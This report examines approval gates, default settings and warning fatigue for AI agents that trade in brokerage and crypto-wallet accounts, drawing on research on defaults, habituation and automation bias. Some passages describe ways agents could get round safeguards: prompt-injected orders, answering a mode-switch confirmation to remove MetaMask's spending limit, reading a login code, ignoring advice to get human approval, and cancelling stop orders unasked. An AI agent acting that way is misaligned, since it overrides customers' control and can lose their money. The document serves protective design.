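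| 1,000 shares instead of 25 | Customer can stop it | Passes | Stops it if set below $40,000 | Customer can stop it |
| Preview of 25 shares, order for 1,000 | Customer can stop it | Stops it | Stops it if set below $40,000 | Customer can stop it |
| Same order sent twice | Customer can stop the repeat | Passes after a second dry run | Passes | Customer can discard the repeat |
| Outdated news or balance | Rarely visible | Passes | Passes at a normal size | Rarely visible |
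| Order planted by prompt injection | Only if the customer notices | Passes | Reduces the loss | Only if the customer notices |
| Bad idea, correctly executed | Passes | Passes | Reduces the loss | Passes |

Now take the customer who wanted $1,000 worth of a $40 share and whose agent put 1000 in the share field.

The client prompt should catch this, but it may show the customer only what is in the call, which is a ticker symbol and the number 1000. A customer who has just asked for $1,000 worth could easily think that looks right. A ticket that shows an estimated cost of $40,000 is much harder to misread. The broker can calculate that figure for every order, but the client has it only if the agent has already looked up the price or run a preview.

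Of the two default caps, only Webull's would have stopped the order, and it would still have allowed up to 250 shares, ten times what the customer wanted. tastytrade's would have allowed up to 1,250 in a cash account, fifty times the intended number. These defaults have to suit a wide range of customers, but someone who never spends more than $1,000 at a time could set the cap at $1,500, which would limit this order to 37 shares.

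If the broker holds the agent's orders as drafts, each order waits until the customer opens it, and the cost of a mistake depends on whether the customer reads the draft.

### Other routes into the account

Most accounts accept orders through several routes, and a gate protects only one of them. At tastytrade, for example, the token belongs to a program that customers run on their own computers, but the broker's underlying API takes orders directly. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart* advises agents to do a dry run first, but its sample order contains no token. It also tells agents to get "explicit human approval" before trading with real money, which is sound advice, but an agent could ignore it. tastytrade also does not filter out repeated submissions on this route, so an agent that resends an order after a timeout may buy twice.

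Independent developers have built their own servers on such interfaces. One, for tastytrade accounts, is listed on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and offers the dry run as a way to test orders. Another works with Charles Schwab accounts and requests approval through the messaging service Discord before it changes anything. The customer can remove that step by starting the server with the flag `--jesus-take-the-wheel`, according to Glama's *Schwab Model Context Protocol Server*. So although Schwab is being cautious in the trial of its own AI connection, a customer with access to its software interface can already connect an agent that trades.

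One company can also offer access to the same account with and without a confirmation step. B2Broker supplies trading software to brokers. The AI chat in its trading terminal asks the customer to confirm each trade, but its full-access connection for outside agents does not. B2Broker's *Full-access safety* warns that a successful prompt injection could move real money before the customer notices. A separate read-only connection has no trading tools.

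According to B2Broker, when a customer revokes an agent's access, the agent can't obtain new credentials, but those it already holds work until they expire because B2Broker can't cancel them immediately. B2Broker recommends also disconnecting the agent in the AI client, which takes effect at once if the customer still controls the client.

Browser agents are the hardest case because they can use the customer's login to submit a draft order. A broker could prevent this by requiring a fingerprint or a code on the customer's phone for each submission. That would also add a step for every customer who trades by hand, and it would fail if the agent could read the code.

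### Cancellations

Most of these gates cover placing an order, but some do not cover cancelling one. At tastytrade, the agent needs a token to place, edit or replace an order but not to cancel one. The two cancellation tools have no dry run and cancel the order on the first call.

Cancelling an order can be expensive. Suppose a customer owns 500 shares bought at $40 and has a standing order to sell them if the price falls to $36. If that order fills near $36, the customer loses about $2,000. If the agent has cancelled the order, perhaps because it looked old, and the price falls to $28, the loss is $6,000. The customer never sees a ticket for the cancellation, because the agent has not bought or sold anything.

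When an agent has just sent a mistaken order, the best response is to cancel it immediately, before it fills. If every cancellation required approval, the order could fill within seconds while the agent waited. A broker could instead let the agent cancel orders it placed itself and require the customer's approval to cancel any others.

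## Does the default setting matter?

The default probably matters a lot to customers who never open the settings page, and less to those who connected an agent so they could stop clicking. According to Inskip, Robinhood turns trade approvals on by default for the agents inside its own app and off for outside agents that connect through MCP.

### How Robinhood's setting came about

At its May launch, Robinhood had customers choose during card set-up whether to approve an agent's purchases, but it promised only previews for trades. In August, Robinhood's help page on agent trading still mentioned no equivalent setting.

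By then the company was building one. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, from about July, set the terms for employees testing the in-app agent before its release. It describes the setting in more detail than Robinhood's public announcements, although the terms for customers may differ. Robinhood warned the testers that the setting was unfinished and might not work, and that its default could change without notice.

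On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced the in-app agents and described approval as a setting that is "shown during setup and defaults to on". Customers can change it at any time. Press reports differed. Roberts wrote that users could opt for a confirmation process, which suggests that it is off by default. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reported that customers approve each order by default and can turn approvals off, which matches the company's description.

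There is less evidence on the default for external agents. Finder does not mention the default that Inskip reported, and Robinhood's product page advertises "approvals turned on by default" beside an item about connecting external agents. A customer could easily assume that this covers external agents too, so the setting is worth checking in the app.

Robinhood lets outside agents skip confirmation unless the customer objects, but its default is the opposite when customers trade by hand. They see confirmation messages unless they activate Auto-send. Robinhood warns customers that Auto-send "increases chances of accidental trades" and periodically makes them acknowledge its disclosures again.

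One possible reason is that the AI client often shows its own approval prompt, which a second one from Robinhood would duplicate. But Robinhood also accepts clients that never show one.

### MetaMask's two modes

MetaMask, a crypto wallet, makes users pick a mode when they set up a wallet for an agent. It recommends Guard Mode for most people and offers Beast Mode to "power users who want fewer interruptions" (*Trading modes*).

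In Guard Mode, the user lists the networks, addresses and token recipients that the agent may deal with, and sets a limit on how much can leave the wallet in any 24 hours. The agent can transact within those rules without asking. Anything outside them pauses until the user approves it through a phone notification or an email link. Beast Mode removes the lists and the limit, but MetaMask still scans for threats, and malicious or risky transactions need approval.

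Guard Mode would have paused the agent's transfer of 52 million tokens to a stranger if the recipient was not on the list. Beast Mode would probably have let it through, since a large gift to an ordinary address is not malicious.

Guard Mode requests approval only for exceptions, so a user might get no requests on a routine day. Robinhood's setting requires approval for every trade, which gives an active customer a much stronger reason to turn it off.

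### What research on defaults found

The best-known evidence concerns organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed, compared with 82 per cent of those who were donors unless they opted out and 79 per cent of those who had to choose without a default. In European countries, recorded consent ranged from about 4 to 28 per cent under opt-in systems and from about 86 to nearly 100 per cent under opt-out systems.

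Recorded consent does not guarantee a transplant, however, because families and hospitals also affect what happens. When Adam Arshad and colleagues compared 35 countries in 2019, they found no significant difference in deceased donation between opt-in and opt-out systems. Similarly, the share of a broker's customers with approvals switched on would not measure how many mistakes those customers catch.

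Pensions provide stronger evidence because researchers could track actual contributions in company records. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Of those employees, 86 per cent participated, compared with 49 per cent of people hired in the year before the change. Most of the new participants also kept the default contribution rate of 3 per cent.

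Later work found that some of this effect fades. James Choi and colleagues, in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), followed nine retirement plans, accounting for people who changed jobs or withdrew their savings, and found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6 per cent of income. They also found that when contributions were set to rise every year by default, only 40 per cent of employees had an increase on the first scheduled date. People seem less likely to keep a default when they keep noticing what it costs them.

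Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Here d measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice, a common approximation converts it into a ratio of odds:

odds ratio = exp(d × π / √3) ≈ 3.4

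If half of customers would have approvals on when the default is off, an effect of this size implies that about 77 per cent would when the default is on. But the effect varied widely across studies. Several found no significant effect, and in two, fewer people chose an option when it was the default.

The average effect is also in doubt, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented, and found an average effect of 0.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data to correct for publication bias and got 0.04, with a range from 0 to 0.14. In the example above, an effect of 0.04 would move customers from 50 to 52 per cent.

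That correction doesn't show that defaults fail, because it also covers reminders, labels and other nudges, and the results varied widely between studies. The pension result is also too large to dismiss as publication bias. But the 0.68 is probably too high, and it comes mostly from choices that people make once, whereas a trader with approvals on faces the consequences of the default at every order.

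### Why defaults work, and whether the reasons apply to traders

In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Isaac Dinner and colleagues set out three explanations for why people keep defaults: changing a default takes effort, people read it as a recommendation, and they use it as the reference point for judging the alternatives.

People normally keep a default setting because changing it takes effort. An employee who stays in a pension plan has nothing further to do, but a customer who keeps trade approvals on has to respond to every order, while turning them off takes one visit to the settings. If that visit takes 60 seconds and each approval takes 10, turning approvals off saves time overall by the seventh order. An active trader may mind the interruption more than the lost time.

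So saving effort gives most customers a reason to leave confirmation off if that is the default, and to turn it off if it isn't. The exception is a customer whose agent trades once a month, because skipping confirmations would take more than half a year to save the minute spent changing the setting.

**An implied recommendation** should carry more weight with people who are new to agents. If Robinhood turns approvals on by default, a beginner may reasonably conclude that the company thinks someone ought to check the trades. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people saw them as advice or as the status quo. But Robinhood also promotes a forthcoming feature called Loops, which suggests the opposite because it can run a strategy overnight "while you sleep", when customers can't approve trades.

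The reference point depends on what the customer expected. For someone used to placing every order by hand, turning approvals off means giving up a protection. Someone who signed up for an agent that trades on its own may see each approval request as a fault in the product.

A trader who doesn't want to approve each order therefore has little reason to leave a default approval gate on, except perhaps respect for the broker's advice. Users of coding agents tend to move towards automatic approval as they gain experience. Brokerage customers may do the same, but no published figures show how many switch approvals on or off.

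### The case against each default

If the gate is off by default, it mainly protects people who already knew they needed it. A customer has to know that the setting exists, expect the agent to make mistakes, and turn the gate on before the first one. A customer who assumes that an agent always asks for approval has no reason to look for the setting, and is the most likely to be surprised by an order for 1,000 shares.

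A broker could reply that people who connect outside agents are not typical customers. The Information reported in July that most were treating their agent accounts as an experiment, and that some seemed to use them more for research than for trading. Robinhood called them "tech-savvy". Many may already have an approval prompt in their AI client, and the separate account limits what the agent can trade with.

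This reply is only partly convincing, because adding a web address to Claude or ChatGPT doesn't take much technical skill. It also relies on the client's approval prompt, which the customer may have turned off months earlier for a different reason.

One objection to a default-on gate is that most people may switch it off. It would then protect few customers and create a record that the rest chose to go without it. In the test agreement, Robinhood made users responsible for "the state of this setting" and for every trade while it was off. Users also accepted that they might not see quotes or disclosures they would normally see when placing a trade themselves.

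A precedent comes from American banks, which since 2010 have needed a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday debit card payments. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), Lauren Willis argued that this protective default was weak because banks wanted customers to give it up and made that easy. Customers who overdrew often, and so stood to pay the most, were especially likely to consent. A broker that earns more when customers trade more has a similar motive to make approvals easy to switch off, and its most active customers have the most to gain from switching them off.

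An approval gate that is on by default can protect more people than an optional one, even if most customers turn it off. Suppose 1,000 customers start with approvals on and 70 per cent turn them off. That leaves 300 with a gate. If they had started with approvals off and 5 per cent had turned them on, only 50 would have one. These percentages are invented, but when few people opt in, the default-on gate protects more customers unless nearly everybody turns it off. It also covers everyone's first few orders, when they are still learning how the agent interprets requests.

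The worry about blame is not unique to this default. Robinhood already tells customers who connect outside agents that they are responsible for the trades, whether or not they have changed the setting. If the gate were off by default, they would have the same responsibility but less warning. Whether such terms hold up in a dispute is a separate legal question.

Requiring users to choose at set-up avoids some of these problems, because nobody ends up without a gate by accident. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied a company that required new employees to decide whether to join its pension plan. The requirement raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with an opt-in system. In their model, a forced choice works better when people procrastinate and want very different things, but automatic enrolment works better when they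 understand little about the decision.

Both conditions apply to agent trading. A long-term investor and a day trader want different settings, and neither knows much about the agent on the first day because they have seen its advertising but not yet its mistakes. It would be better to start with approvals on and ask customers to actively choose a setting after they have reviewed some real orders. Robinhood's in-app version partly prompts that choice by showing the setting during set-up, but a customer can leave it unchanged without thinking about it.

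### What makes an approval setting meaningful?

A default has little value if the agent can change it or if some orders bypass it. Five questions help test a setting, but the public descriptions of Robinhood's and MetaMask's controls answer only some of them.

| Question | Robinhood's in-app agents | MetaMask's agent wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the setting? | The customer, at any time | Anyone who can run the wallet's commands |
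| Can the agent change it? | Not stated | Possibly, depending on how the user confirms |
| Do scheduled tasks obey it? | Probably, but the test terms are ambiguous | A transaction that needs approval pauses the job |
| Does switching it off need a fresh login? | Not stated | It needs a confirmation of an unspecified kind |
| What remains when it is off? | A separate account, and approval for certain trades | Threat scanning, and approval for malicious or risky transactions |

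MetaMask's description of its controls suggests that an agent may find it easier to remove the 24-hour limit than to raise it. In Guard Mode, raising the limit requires approval through the user's phone or email. Switching to Beast Mode removes the limit, but MetaMask says only that the command "prompts for confirmation". If that prompt appears in the terminal where the agent is working, the agent might answer it. A user can also select Beast Mode during set-up by adding `--mode beast` to the command, so an agent that runs the set-up could make the choice itself. MetaMask could fix this by requiring the same phone or email approval for the switch, although an email link would not help if the agent can read the user's inbox.

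Scheduled tasks matter because they trade when nobody is watching. In the test version of Robinhood's agent, an automation could run as often as every minute and place one or more trades each time. That could mean 390 or more approval requests in a regular trading day of six and a half hours, and few people would keep approvals on for long. Under the terms, an automation can keep trading on its own if approvals are off, which implies that it has to wait if they are on. But the instructions for restoring the normal flow are to turn approvals on and also pause or delete any automations, and the second step would be unnecessary if the setting fully controlled them.

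Turning approvals back on also does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. A customer who turns them back on after seeing a mistake therefore has to cancel any open orders separately.

A fresh login, ideally with a fingerprint or a code that the agent can't read, would show that a person had made the change. It would also slow down a customer who switches approvals off in irritation. Periodic reminders, which Robinhood already uses for Auto-send, would help customers who turned approvals off months ago and have forgotten.

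With approvals off, how much a customer can lose depends on the limits that remain. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* still has a monthly spending limit, but the limits on trades are less clear. Roberts reported that users can limit how much an agent trades at a time, but a month later Inskip found no order cap enforced by the broker. The limit Roberts mentions may be an instruction to the agent, or a feature that had not yet been released. Without a cap, the main protection is the amount of money in the separate account. However, the test terms allowed an account with borrowing, in which the customer can lose more than the original deposit.

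## What do studies of warnings and confirmation dialogs show?

Requiring approval protects customers only if they look at what they approve. Studies of app permissions, browser warnings and drug-safety alerts show that people often don't, and that they tend to look less as they see more messages. The results vary widely, though, with some browser warnings stopping nine people in ten and others only three.

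### Permission lists and consent notices

Android phones used to show users a list of an app's permissions, such as sending text messages or reading contacts, before they installed it. Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people read the list in *Android Permissions* (2012). They surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. About 17 per cent of each group looked at the permissions. Of the 24 observed users whose attention the researchers scored, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but skipped it, and ten were unaware of it. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions testing whether they understood the permissions.

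Three of the ten participants who skipped the permission list said they used to read it. About 90 per cent of apps triggered one, and one participant had stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it. Yet 22 of the 25 participants read other users' reviews during the same installation, so they were willing to read text that helped them decide whether the app was any good. An order ticket contains both kinds of text, since its price and quantity concern what the customer wants and the disclosures underneath concern what might go wrong.

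A dialog's appearance also affects how people respond. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve versions. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. Polite requests and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent, probably because those versions looked less like the agreements they were used to clicking through.

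Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, showed 150 students different cookie notices. Those who saw a highlighted "select all" button agreed to more uses of their data, remembered their choices less accurately and regretted them more often. A broker that put an "approve all" button above ten draft orders could expect similar results.

### Browser warnings in everyday use

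*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that the override rate, the share of browser warnings that people dismissed and proceeded past, depended heavily on the warning and the browser. It used records of 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to people who had agreed to share usage data. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that almost nobody heeds browser warnings.

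| Warning | Override rate in Firefox | Override rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site contains malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site imitates another to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The gap in the last row has several causes, although it is often taken as proof that design matters. Chrome did not let people past certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, which Akhawe and Felt estimated could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also saved exceptions, whereas Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Someone who turns back from one suspicious site and visits another nine times therefore has an override rate of 50 per cent in Firefox and 90 per cent in Chrome.

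The results in the first two rows may reflect the warnings' accuracy more than their design. People mostly obeyed warnings about malicious software or stolen passwords, and almost all of those were correct, while many certificate warnings came from badly configured but harmless websites.

There were also signs of warning fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56 per cent of certificate warnings, and people dismissed it 82 per cent of the time. Expired certificates made up 18 per cent, and people dismissed those warnings 57 per cent of the time. People also dismissed the most common error fastest, with about half of dismissals coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Neither interval is long enough to read much. When Chrome offered an explanation behind a "Help me understand" button, people opened it for 1.6 per cent of warnings,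 so if a broker puts an order's total cost behind "details", few people are likely to see it.

### What repetition does to attention

Habituation means that a person responds less to a stimulus after seeing it many times. The person does not decide to respond less, and often does not notice. In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (2014), Anderson, Vance and colleagues used brain scans and found that activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply as participants saw the same warnings again.

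In a longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. While a warning was on screen, participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, then fell again.

People who look at a warning less may still respond correctly, because they may recognise it at a glance. So the researchers ran a field experiment with 102 students, who downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday for three weeks on their own phones. Before each download, a notice listed the app's permissions. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions that should make them refuse an app, including one to charge purchases to their credit card. They believed that the app store had no connection to the researchers, and that they could lose their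 course credit if they approved too many dangerous apps.

At the start, the students rejected 87 per cent of the dangerous apps. After three weeks of only about five notices a day, those who always saw the same design rejected 55 per cent.

The researchers' statistical model makes it possible to estimate the decline notice by notice. For a typical student who always saw the same design, the chance of rejecting a dangerous app after n earlier notices was

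P(n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.082 − 0.027n)))

This gives 89 per cent at the first notice, 73 per cent after 40 and 54 per cent after 71, the average number each student saw. If order tickets tired people at the same rate, a customer who had confirmed 40 correct orders would miss an incorrect one about a quarter of the time. The rate for orders could easily be faster or slower, but the example shows that a gate can become much less effective without anyone becoming wholly inattentive.

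In the model, a day or more without notices restored as much caution as about 29 notices had removed, although the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be close to zero.

Habituation can also spread from one message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a small notification showing their score. Some saw a security warning after their first picture and others after their fifteenth. Those who had dismissed 14 harmless notifications paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it, even though they had never seen it before. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notifications.

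Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) have since tested the idea in two field experiments and another brain-scan study. Habituation to ordinary notifications again carried over to warnings, but less so when the warnings looked different or required a different action to dismiss.

This matters for permission prompts in AI clients, which can look much the same for a price lookup as for a purchase. The Robinhood share purchase described earlier takes six tool calls, and only the last can spend money. A customer who leaves every tool on "ask each time" clicks through five harmless prompts for each one that can spend money. Letting the read-only tools run without approval would probably make this customer safer.

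### Drug-safety alerts in medicine

Hospitals have measured responses to repeated alerts more thoroughly than anyone else, because prescribing software records every alert and what the doctor did about it. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug, or a dose that is too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can usually override the warning.

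*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. A high override rate may only mean that the alerts are poor, so it helps to know how many of the overrides were right.

In a 2014 study of American outpatient care, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 53 per cent of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged 53 per cent of them appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at similar rates, about 77 and 78 per cent, but reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 per cent of the kidney ones.

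A broker that looked only at its approval statistics would have the same problem. If customers approve 98 per cent of an agent's orders, the agent may be excellent or the customers may have stopped reading. To find out which, someone has to check a sample of the approved orders against what the customers asked for.

### Habituation, tiredness or a sensible decision?

The term "approval fatigue" describes a decline in scrutiny but not its cause. The customer may have habituated to the ticket, may be tired, or may have sensibly concluded that the agent is nearly always right, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

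| Explanation | Would a new design help? | Would a break help? | Would people check more if errors became common? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Yes | Yes, partly | Not by itself |
| Tiredness | Little | Yes | Little |
| A sensible decision to ignore | No | No | Yes, once they noticed |

In the Batman experiment, Vance and colleagues tested for tiredness by showing some participants a picture quite unlike the notifications instead of a warning. Participants worn out by fifteen rounds should have been slow or careless with the picture too. The researchers concluded that tiredness did not explain the result. But the task took only about five minutes, so it is weak evidence about a trader at the end of a long day.

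It is harder to rule out that the students in the app experiment made a sensible decision to disregard the notices. None of them was harmed by a dangerous app, so they may have learned that the notices were false alarms. But this was equally true of a second group, whose notices kept changing in appearance, and that group stayed much more careful. Learning from false alarms can't explain the difference between the groups, although it may explain part of the decline in care in both.

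Evidence from medicine partly contradicts the habituation explanation. In a 2017 study of 112 primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of reminders fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. It also fell when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But clinicians did not gradually lose interest in a newly introduced alert, as they would have if habituation were the cause. They seem to have been responding to overload and to messages that contained no new information.

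Whether ignoring a ticket is sensible depends on the stakes. If a check costs c, a mistake costs L, and the check catches every mistake, then skipping it pays only when the share of wrong orders p is below

p = c / L

Suppose a check takes ten seconds and the customer values their time at $30 an hour, so that c is about 8 cents. The mistaken order for 1,000 shares cost $390 after the price fell 1 per cent. At that loss, skipping the check makes sense only if fewer than about one in 4,700 orders is wrong. For a $5 purchase where a mistake might cost 5 cents, checking is never worth the time. A customer may therefore be rational to approve small orders without reading them, but the habit becomes expensive if it carries over to large orders.

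### Which remedies have worked?

**Changing the appearance** of the notices slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the app experiment, the second group saw notices that varied in colour, layout and animation. Both groups rejected 87 per cent of dangerous apps at the start. After three weeks, the second group rejected 76 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the group that saw the fixed design. The researchers had to introduce new versions every few days. A broker might hesitate to do this with an order ticket, because customers find the quantity quickly when it is always in the same place.

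Extra clicks appear to do little to stop people from overriding a warning. Chrome required two clicks to get past a warning about malicious software and Firefox required one, yet Chrome's override rate was higher. In Firefox's three-click certificate warning, about 85 per cent of people who reached the final step completed the override. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary. Their comparison wasn't an experiment, but it gives no reason to expect that adding a second "Are you sure?" button would help much.

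Dialogs that delay people or force them to interact have worked better. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested dialogs that highlighted the most important text or briefly prevented people from continuing. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, 2014), had people dismiss the same dialog repeatedly, then changed the text in one field. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after heavy repetition as after light repetition. More people responded when the dialog delayed them, but some of these designs also became less effective with repetition. The two that remained effective required people to move the mouse across the important text or type it out.

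That result is encouraging for order tickets, although the experiment lasted one sitting rather than months of trading. To confirm an order, the user should type out its total cost, since the number of shares is easy to mistake for dollars.

Changing what a dialog tells people can also help. In an experiment with AI agents, reviewers approved 55 per cent of unsafe actions when they saw a bare prompt, and 24 per cent when the prompt set out the user's instructions, the relevant history and the consequences (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*).

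**Showing fewer alerts** has the best support in everyday use, though mostly from comparisons without random assignment. Nidhi Shah and colleagues reported in 2006 on prescribing software in the Boston area that interrupted doctors only for the more serious alerts and displayed the other 71 per cent on the screen without interrupting. Doctors accepted 67 per cent of the alerts that interrupted them, a much higher share than most systems achieve. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals in 2009 that used the same list of drug interactions. Doctors accepted 29 per cent of moderately severe alerts at the hospital that varied the display by severity, and 10 per cent at the one that showed every alert in the same way.

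Böhme and Grossklags give an economic reason for this in *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011). Users have limited attention, and every needless prompt uses up some that they may need for another warning. The company that shows the prompt doesn't bear that loss, so it has little reason to show fewer. An AI client that asks users to approve every price lookup looks careful, but it leaves them with less attention for the broker's order ticket.

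The most forceful remedy is to make warnings very difficult to override. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2010, of an alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic. Doctors who faced a nearly complete block dropped the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for doctors under the usual practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A broker that makes approval too difficult could also cause harm, though on a smaller scale, for example by delaying a sale while the price falls.

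### What carries over to approving orders

Customers have a large advantage over the people in most of these studies because they know what they asked for. Android users had to understand what "read phone state and identity" meant before they could judge whether an app should have that permission. A customer who asked for a particular order only has to compare the ticket with that request, so a wrong size or direction should be easier to catch than a dangerous permission.

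The advantage shrinks when the agent chooses what to buy. The customer, much like the Android user, then has to read a list of unfamiliar items and guess which one is out of place.

Seeing the financial result of an approval should also restore some caution. Nobody in the app experiment lost anything by accepting a dangerous app, whereas a trader who approves a bad order will see the effect in the account, probably the same day. But evidence from medicine is a reason not to rely on this too much. Doctors also choose their orders themselves, with a patient's health at stake, yet the reviewers in Nanji's study disagreed with nearly half of the overrides they checked.

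Order approval may be harder in two respects. A browser warning alerts people to a problem, while an order ticket looks the same whether the order is right or wrong. The customer has to find the problem unprompted, and may also trust the figures because a capable agent produced them. Errors are probably much rarer too. More than a third of the notices in the app experiment listed a dangerous permission, so the students had regular practice at refusing. If an agent gets one order in a hundred wrong, a customer could approve orders for months before having a reason to reject one.

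How often the customer trades may matter more than any of this. Someone who approves one order a month has weeks to recover between tickets and little opportunity to habituate, unless they already tap "confirm" out of habit from using other apps. An active trader with thirty approvals a day would see more tickets in three days than the students saw notices in three weeks.

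## Do people check what a machine proposes?

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, mostly with pilots and doctors, and distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong proposal even though other information contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

A customer who approves the mistaken order for 1,000 shares makes a commission error. A gate gives less protection against omission errors. Suppose the customer has told the agent to propose a sale whenever a holding falls 15 per cent, and the agent misses such a fall. The customer gets no ticket to reject and, if they rely on the agent, may not look at the price for weeks.

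### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

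*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this and four related studies, gives the detailed results. The aid did not flag 6 of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instrument readings, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time.

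The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it was right on the remaining 88. A trading agent could similarly reduce the total number of mistakes while making the customer worse at catching those that remain. The students followed the aid even though they thought it was sometimes wrong. On average they guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

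*Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes a related test in which professional pilots did no better. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. If a broker asked its customers whether they read their order tickets, the answers would probably be similarly unreliable.

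Outside the cockpit, the effect is common but often smaller. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 papers in 2012 and called it "a fairly robust and generic effect", as *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* notes. They could pool results only for medical software, where wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 44). This increase is relative, so if doctors working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

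### Why training and expertise help so little

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible to complacency, and that practice does not cure it. They explain that people with several things to do give less attention to whatever seems to be working well, which is usually sensible. Practice can't remove the habit because each correct proposal gives people another reason to look elsewhere. Some people even look at an instrument that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows.

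A study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues found that expertise only partly protected against wrong suggestions. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The trust-building phase is worryingly similar to the ten qualifying trades at Interactive Brokers.

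Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, but one kind of training has reduced it. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that telling students they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or giving the student a co-pilot. Students who were taught about automation bias itself followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, though they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce. A line on the ticket that reads "Please review your order carefully" is therefore unlikely to achieve much, but showing new customers real examples of agent mistakes might help.

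### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

In these experiments the machine was wrong fairly often. A useful trading agent should make far fewer mistakes, but each mistake is harder to catch when mistakes are rare.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. People looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, a rough imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

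Experts at work show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cancer cases to a hospital's ordinary breast screening over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of them. Six radiologists later reviewed the same images in a session where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

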